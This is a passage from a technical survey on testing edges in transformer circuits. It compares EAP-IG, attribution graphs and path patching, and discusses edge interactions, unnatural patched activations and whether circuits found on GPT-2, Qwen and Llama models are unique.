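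Isolating Path Effects, which scores complete paths, nearly matches exact patching on GPT-2 when it uses counterfactual values. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, it does only slightly better than random edges, and Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in that model. Qwen2.5 0.5B has 24 layers of 14 heads, which gives about 180,000 edges. It has 5.5 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but roughly 10²⁴ times as many paths.

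### Single prompts and smaller circuits

Most of these results average edge scores over many prompts. Wu and Barez looked for the edges responsible for a model's answer to a single prompt and found EAP-IG much less reliable. On the indirect-object task, 1,000 edges recovered about 65% of GPT-2 small's performance when the scores came from the whole dataset. When the scores came from one prompt, the circuit for that prompt recovered less than 50% on average.

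The problem was greater on harder questions. For astronomy questions in Llama 3.2 1B, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to do better than random selection. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 did not help. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the gradients and partly to interactions between edges, which more steps cannot remove.

They tested whether the model needed so many edges by paraphrasing each question nine times. They scored the edges on every version, built ten circuits, ran each on the original question and kept the best. To measure a circuit's quality, they divided its deviation from the model by the gap between the model's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts, then subtracted the result from 1. They counted negative values as 0.

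On general-knowledge questions, the best of ten circuits scored about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 to reach that score. Choosing the best of ten results raises a score somewhat, but in a control on the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. So there are small circuits that reproduce much of an answer, but the edge scores from a single prompt are often too imprecise to find them.

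Such a circuit need not be the only one. In one indirect-object example, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each, obtained from the dataset, the original prompt and five paraphrases, and found only 66 edges common to all seven.

Senthil Kumar compared gradient methods across eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and four tasks. For each method, the comparison used the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the full model's. EAP circuits had about 2.3 times as many edges as EAP-IG circuits on average, and random rankings needed almost 13 times as many. Averaging the gradient makes a considerable difference to small circuits, even where EAP and EAP-IG have similar CMDs.

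The main experiment trained the models to use fewer edges. It repeatedly removed the edges with the lowest EAP-IG scores, then adjusted a small set of additional weights so that the remaining circuit reproduced the original model's predictions. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits. Nineteen were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset exactly, and eleven of those contained no smaller subset that worked. These tests apply to the retrained models. The original models usually give the same answers but may not depend on the same few edges.

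*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) computes the gradients differently. It adapts the benchmark's integrated-gradient methods to a technique called RelP, which treats some of the model's internal quantities as constants during the backward pass, so the gradient ignores how they would change. The paper tests RelP on Llama 3.1.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without using counterfactual prompts. They compute gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the gradients share. They then rank heads and MLP weights by how strongly they contribute to those directions. They report results comparable to or better than the EAP methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model. But the method doesn't rank edges, so it cannot replace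 path patching for finding which receiver a head affects.

### Exact edges in attribution graphs

The gradient gives exact edge values in attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if its input is high enough. An active feature adds fixed vectors, scaled by its activation, to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

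An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and error nodes, which supply the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. To calculate the edges, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt.

Freezing these quantities removes every non-linear step between one feature's output and a later feature's input. The attention heads and the normalisation become linear, and the features replace the non-linear MLP layers. Each feature's output enters the sum as a separate source.

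Let *a*ₛ be the activation of a source feature, *d*ₛ the vector it writes, *J* the combined matrix for all the frozen routes to the target, and *e*ₜ the vector with which the target reads the stream. For a source that writes to one layer, the edge is

*a*ₛ × (*e*ₜ · *J* *d*ₛ).

If a source writes to several layers, the edge is the sum of such terms. The edges into a feature, plus a constant, sum exactly to the feature's input before the threshold. The gradient is the same everywhere along these routes, so it doesn't need to be averaged.

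Suppose *s*, *m* and *r* in the four-path example are features. The edges into *r* are then 2 from *s* and 4 from *m*, and adding the constant −3 gives *r* an input of 3. In an attribution graph, the 4 is *m*'s exact contribution to that input. It doesn't measure how far *r*'s output would drop if *m* were removed, because the output also depends on the threshold. EAP also gave 4 for *m*→*r*, but as an estimate of the drop in *y*, which is actually 3.

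An edge also combines all the attention heads and other frozen routes between two features, so it does not identify which head carried the signal. It also leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Wu and Barez point out that such substitutes often fail to reconstruct a model's activations accurately and take a lot of compute to train, so they look for circuits in the original model.

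The largest omission in attribution graphs is how the model computes its attention patterns. Because those patterns are frozen, changing a head's query has no effect. In the indirect-object task, an attribution graph can therefore include the route that copies "Mary" to the output, but not the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name-movers' queries. Path patching can measure that signal because it recomputes the name-movers' attention.

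## Does an edge effect show that two components communicate?

When a researcher replaces what S-inhibition head 8.6 sends to the query of name-mover 9.9 and the logit difference falls, the usual conclusion is that 9.9 uses information from 8.6. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The experiment changed only the sender's message to the receiver.
2. The receiver handles the altered input as it handles ordinary inputs.
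3. The change in the output reflects the receiver's use of that message.

In a real transformer, each premise holds only approximately. How closely it holds depends on what the experimenter froze, which replacement values they used, and what they checked besides the output.

### Other routes and other senders

Because Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP layers, an effect can appear even without a direct connection between sender and receiver. Suppose the receiver in the four-path example ignored *s* and computed *r* = max(0, *m* − 1). On the original input, *r* would still be 3. Setting *s* to 0 and recomputing *m* would still lower *y* by 3, as in the original network. With *m* frozen, the effect would be 0 rather than the original network's 2. To show that the receiver uses the sender's output directly, the experimenter therefore has to freeze the MLP layers too.

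Layer normalisation can also create a false connection. Suppose a receiver's weights read nothing from the sender and 8 units from the rest of the stream, and the sender's output raises the normalisation divisor from 3 to 4. The receiver's input is 8/4 = 2 in the original run, but removing the sender's contribution changes it to 8/3, or about 2.7. The receiver responds to this change, although the sender affects only the scale of its input. Keeping the divisor at its original-run value of 4 prevents this.

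The problem grows when an experimenter deletes many components at once. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes circuits extracted from small transformers in which most weights are zero. Deleting everything outside a circuit shrank the final residual stream, so the last normalisation amplified what was left, and a few weak contributions could produce the right answer. When the normalisation used the divisors from the intact model instead, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

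An experiment that changes only one term may still change several kinds of information in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists this among the main risks of circuit experiments. For example, a three-name counterfactual removes both the position signal and the token signal from head 8.6, so the effect on 9.9's query does not show which signal 9.9 uses.

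The receiver may also get the same information from other heads. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the attention score of "Mary" relative to "John", and the receiver divides its attention between these two names:

| Heads replaced | Lead of "Mary" in attention score | Attention to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 |
| One | 6 | 0.998 |
| Two | 4 | 0.982 |
| Three | 2 | 0.881 |
| All four | 0 | 0.500 |

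Replacing one of the four messages lowers the attention by only 0.002, so a search that tests one edge at a time would probably discard all four edges. Replacing all four messages together lowers the attention by 0.5.

Interactions between edges appear to be common. Senthil Kumar tested all 169,476 pairs of edges within the small circuits of 48 retrained models, comparing each pair's joint effect with the sum of its separate effects. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and in the median circuit an edge interacted with about seven others. Tests of single edges missed most of these interactions. In the median circuit, only 2.5% to 15% of edges, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points when removed alone. Circuits of similar accuracy from the original models were much larger, and their median was 0%.

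Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report an extreme case in GPT-2 small. They studied three edges that form a single chain, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. They removed these edges from the full model by replacing their signals with zeros, then counted how often the model still preferred the correct name on the indirect-object task:

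| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

All three edges seem irrelevant when tested separately. But the table does not show that the model normally relies on the chain, either. Removing one edge breaks the chain, so if only the chain mattered, removing a second would do no further damage. Removing two edges also lowers accuracy well below 50%, the level expected if the model had merely lost the information it needs to choose between the names. The model then tends to prefer the wrong name, so removing two edges must do more than interrupt one message.

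### Combinations of activations that no prompt produces

In the four-path example, patching the edge *s*→*r* gives the receiver *s* = 0 and *m* = 4. Each value can occur in an ordinary run, but the two never occur together because *m* is always twice *s*. This combination is harmless here because the receiver uses only the sum *s* + *m* − 3. That sum is 1, which an ordinary run with *s* = 4/3 would also give.

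Now suppose the receiver has a second term:

*r* = max(0, *s* + *m* − 3) + max(0, *m* − 2*s* − 1).

In an ordinary run, *m* − 2*s* is 0, so the second term is also 0 and the network behaves as before. But patching *s*→*r* now gives *r* = 1 + 3 = 4. The output rises from 9 to 10 instead of falling to 7, because the patch activates a part of the receiver that no input can activate. Training does little to prevent such behaviour in a real model, because the behaviour never affects the loss.

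*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem more generally. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, the 2025 paper showed that some large patching effects come from circuits the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

Matched counterfactual prompts reduce the risk. If two prompts differ only in the relevant detail, most terms in the residual stream are nearly the same in both runs, so a mixture of the two stays close to each. But matching the prompts cannot make the mixture fully natural, because the terms that differ are the ones under study. When an experimenter patches only head 8.6, name-mover 9.9 receives one signal from a sentence without a repeated name and three signals from a sentence that repeats "John".

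Researchers can measure how unusual the patched activations are, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did for the residual stream of Gemma 3. The cosine similarity between patched and original activations was above 0.99, and their lengths differed by at most 10%, close to the variation between ordinary runs. This is a fairly weak test, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.997, the lower end of the ordinary range, can still differ by a perpendicular component of about 8% of their length, which might contain the whole signal of interest.

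A comparison between two token positions is more convincing. Patching one position recovered 24.3% of the change in the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none. Both patches changed the residual stream by the same small amount, so a general disturbance would not explain the difference. An edge experiment could use a similar control by sending an equally large change from another head to the same receiver.

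*reward-lens* fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is above 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Typical distances increase with the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, the size of a query in GPT-2 small, an ordinary value is about 8 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. For an edge, the check also has to cover the receiver's input, because the sender's replacement output comes from a real run and would look ordinary.

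Unusual combinations are a greater problem for tests of whole circuits. Patching one edge into head 9.9 changes one of the 118 terms in the stream before layer 9, whereas a circuit test may replace almost all of them. For example, with zeros on every other edge, the three-edge chain through head 10.7 still chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. But 10.7 is a negative name-mover, which normally lowers the logit of the recipient's name. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key contain no information about the prompt, so it should attend evenly to all tokens. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. This would explain the high accuracy, but the intact model does not use the head this way.

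The post on weight-sparse circuits reports a similar change. One head in the original model attended strongly to a name, but in the extracted circuit it attended evenly to all tokens. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were close to zero everywhere except at names. The same method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". A search over many combinations of deletions can therefore construct a behaviour that the model does not have. This problem is much less likely to affect a claim about one edge chosen in advance.

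### Effects that depend on freezing

Some edge effects appear only when the experimenter holds other components fixed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a standard example from the study of causation to explain why this can be legitimate. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, then without Suzy's throw the bottle stays intact.

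They applied the same idea to whole heads in GPT-2 small. In ordinary patching, the backup name-movers had a larger effect on the indirect-object task than the primary name-movers, 0.74 compared with 0.14. When they averaged over tests that held various later heads at their original values, the primary heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

An effect that depends on freezing can therefore be real. It measures what a message contributes in the state the model was in, which is closer to what people usually mean by communication. The effect with everything recomputed matters more to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by removing an edge, because it measures what the model would lose without the message.

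But freezing can also create behaviour the model doesn't have. Nainani and colleagues compared attention in the full model and in Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that repeat both names. In the full model, head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, where all other paths carried average values, its attention to "John" was more than twice as strong. Someone who looked only at the circuit's output would wrongly conclude that the head attends more to "John" in the full model.

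Two components may also communicate even when patching the edge between them has no effect. Later heads may compensate for the receiver's changed output, or other senders may supply the same signal. The sender may also pass the same signal on every prompt. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its attention heads needs the token positions from the input, but these are identical in every prompt. Replacing them with another prompt's positions therefore has no effect, and the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros shows that the edge is essential.

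Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the three search methods they compared all used or approximated counterfactual replacement, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the true circuit and made all three methods score edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. With counterfactual replacement, a null result can show at most that the receiver uses nothing from the sender that *differs between these prompts*.

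### Do different tests and searches agree?

Researchers who publish a circuit usually also claim that its edges belong to the mechanism by which the model does a task. The evidence for this claim depends partly on how they tested the circuit. Suppose a circuit in the four-path example has only the edges *s*→*m* and *m*→*y*. A node test gives the counterfactual value to *r*, the only component outside the circuit, and *y* falls to 2 + 4 + 0 = 6. An edge test also replaces the direct signal from *s* to *y*, which is not in the circuit, and *y* falls to 4. The node test's result is higher because it includes the 2 that *y* receives directly from *s*.

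Miller and colleagues measured this difference for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from a node test with average activations. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. An edge test at the token positions named in the hypothesis, which best matches Wang and colleagues' description, gave a median well above 100%, so connections outside the circuit seem to lower the logit difference in the full model. Replacing activations at every token position lowered the score. Using individual counterfactual prompts instead of averages also lowered it, though the drop was not statistically significant in the edge test.

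The score also varied widely between prompts. It was higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence, and the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the score is divided by the model's own logit difference, which was close to zero for those prompts. Changing from nodes to edges can even make a circuit with removable parts appear to have none, according to *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics 1*. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level the researcher uses to describe it, which means testing edges when the claim is about edges.

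Chen and colleagues asked whether a model has only one circuit for a task. They searched for sets of edges that perform the indirect-object task when every other edge carries zeros, with a penalty for reusing edges already found. The search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the correct name every time. They shared only 96 edges, though this is about twice the overlap expected between random sets of these sizes, which is about 46.

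Repeated searches with other methods also gave different circuits, but the amount of agreement depended heavily on the test:

| Search on the indirect-object task | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, counterfactual values | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, matching all next-token probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 |
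| Edge Pruning, choosing the correct name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Search with overlap penalty, zeros, 20 runs | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by optimisation. For ACDC, the researchers changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. About half of a typical ACDC circuit appeared in every run with counterfactual values, compared with about 14% with zeros. Edge Pruning was also much more consistent when it had to reproduce all of the model's next-token probabilities than when it only had to choose between two names.

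The evidence for many separate circuits is therefore strongest when the test is least demanding. Chen and colleagues explain the variety mathematically. If the output is roughly a sum of many small contributions and the model needs only a certain margin to give the right answer, many different subsets of those contributions can supply that margin. This is a reason not to call an edge the only route for some information, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the edge carries information in the full model.

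The parts selected as important can also differ from one prompt to the next. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the names in indirect-object prompts altered the edges selected by EAP. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency across prompts on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers, then formed a task circuit from the components selected for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, this circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt. For individual neurons, the figure was only 3.9%.

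However, the circuits of heads and MLP layers were not specific to their tasks. Zeroing out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing out another task's circuit. The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, but circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another gradient method, RelP, shared only 23%.

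These results concern components, and Li and Subramani simply included the edges between the components they selected. Two tasks could use the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently, so edges might be more specific to a task than components are. Senthil Kumar's experiments provide some support for this. Retraining a model to perform the indirect-object task with fewer edges made that task's circuit about 16 times smaller in later searches, while the circuits for three other tasks stayed the same size. Training can therefore change one task's edges separately, but the experiments don't show that the original edges were already specific to the task.

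### Claims that need an edge experiment

Despite these problems, edge experiments can answer questions that node patching cannot. Compare the four-path example with a network in which the receiver ignores *m*:

*m* = 2*s*

*r* = max(0, 3*s* − 3)

*y* = −*s*/2 + 7*m*/4 + *r*

Both networks give the same output for every *s*. Patching *s*, *m* and *r* one at a time lowers *y* by 9, 7 and 3 in both. Patching the edge *m*→*r* lowers *y* by 3 in the four-path example, but the new network has no such edge. Miller and colleagues point out that two components can both be important even when the connection between them is not. A method that scores nodes and then connects all the important ones will include these unimportant connections by mistake.

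Patching *m* and *r* together would distinguish the two networks here, because it lowers *y* by 7 in the first and 10 in the second. But a node patch on head 8.6 changes the query of 9.9 along with everything else the head affects. An experimenter can observe the change in the query, but needs an edge patch to find out what that change does by itself.

The model's weights can help check whether the receiver uses the sender's output. Multiplying the difference between the sender's original and counterfactual outputs by the receiver's query matrix, with the normalisation divisor fixed, gives the direct change in the query. The dot product of this change with the key at each position, divided by the usual scaling factor, gives the change in that position's attention score. If the predicted changes are close to zero but the patch has a large effect, the effect must come from recomputed MLP layers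 or normalisation.

Attention patterns can show whether the receiver responds as expected, as they did when Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads into the name-movers' queries. The experimenter should also look at both heads in an ordinary run, since head 8.6's behavior in the circuit with averaged paths was misleading.

Patching several senders together can reveal dependencies that single-edge tests miss. In the earlier example with four heads, the joint effect on attention was almost 60 times the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the heads supply interchangeable signals, but it doesn't show how much each head contributes, so it supports a claim about the group better than a claim about any one head.

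Controls help rule out a general disturbance as the cause of an effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls for patching whole heads. The first takes replacement activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any effect that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on those tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. The equivalent controls for an edge would be to patch in a message that preserves the supposed information but changes the rest, and to patch messages from random heads to the same receiver.

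Predicting which answer a replacement should produce is an even better test. Senthil Kumar exchanged the signal that the S-inhibition heads carry in Wang and colleagues' account. In the unmodified model, the answer changed as predicted in 64.5% of prompt pairs, compared with only 3% for a random set of edges of the same size and none for a deliberately false hypothesis. General damage could lower the logit difference, but it would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer this often.

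Testing on new kinds of prompts can expose an explanation that works only by coincidence. In one task from the post on weight-sparse circuits, a model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 circuits that performed well on these prompts used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the shortcut alone.

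Wang and colleagues' account passed a harder test of this kind. If the S-inhibition heads suppress whichever name earlier heads mark as repeated, then marking "Mary" as repeated should hurt the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues used path patching on sentences that repeat both names to measure how earlier heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values. The heads that helped the correct answer through the second "John" hurt it through the second "Mary".
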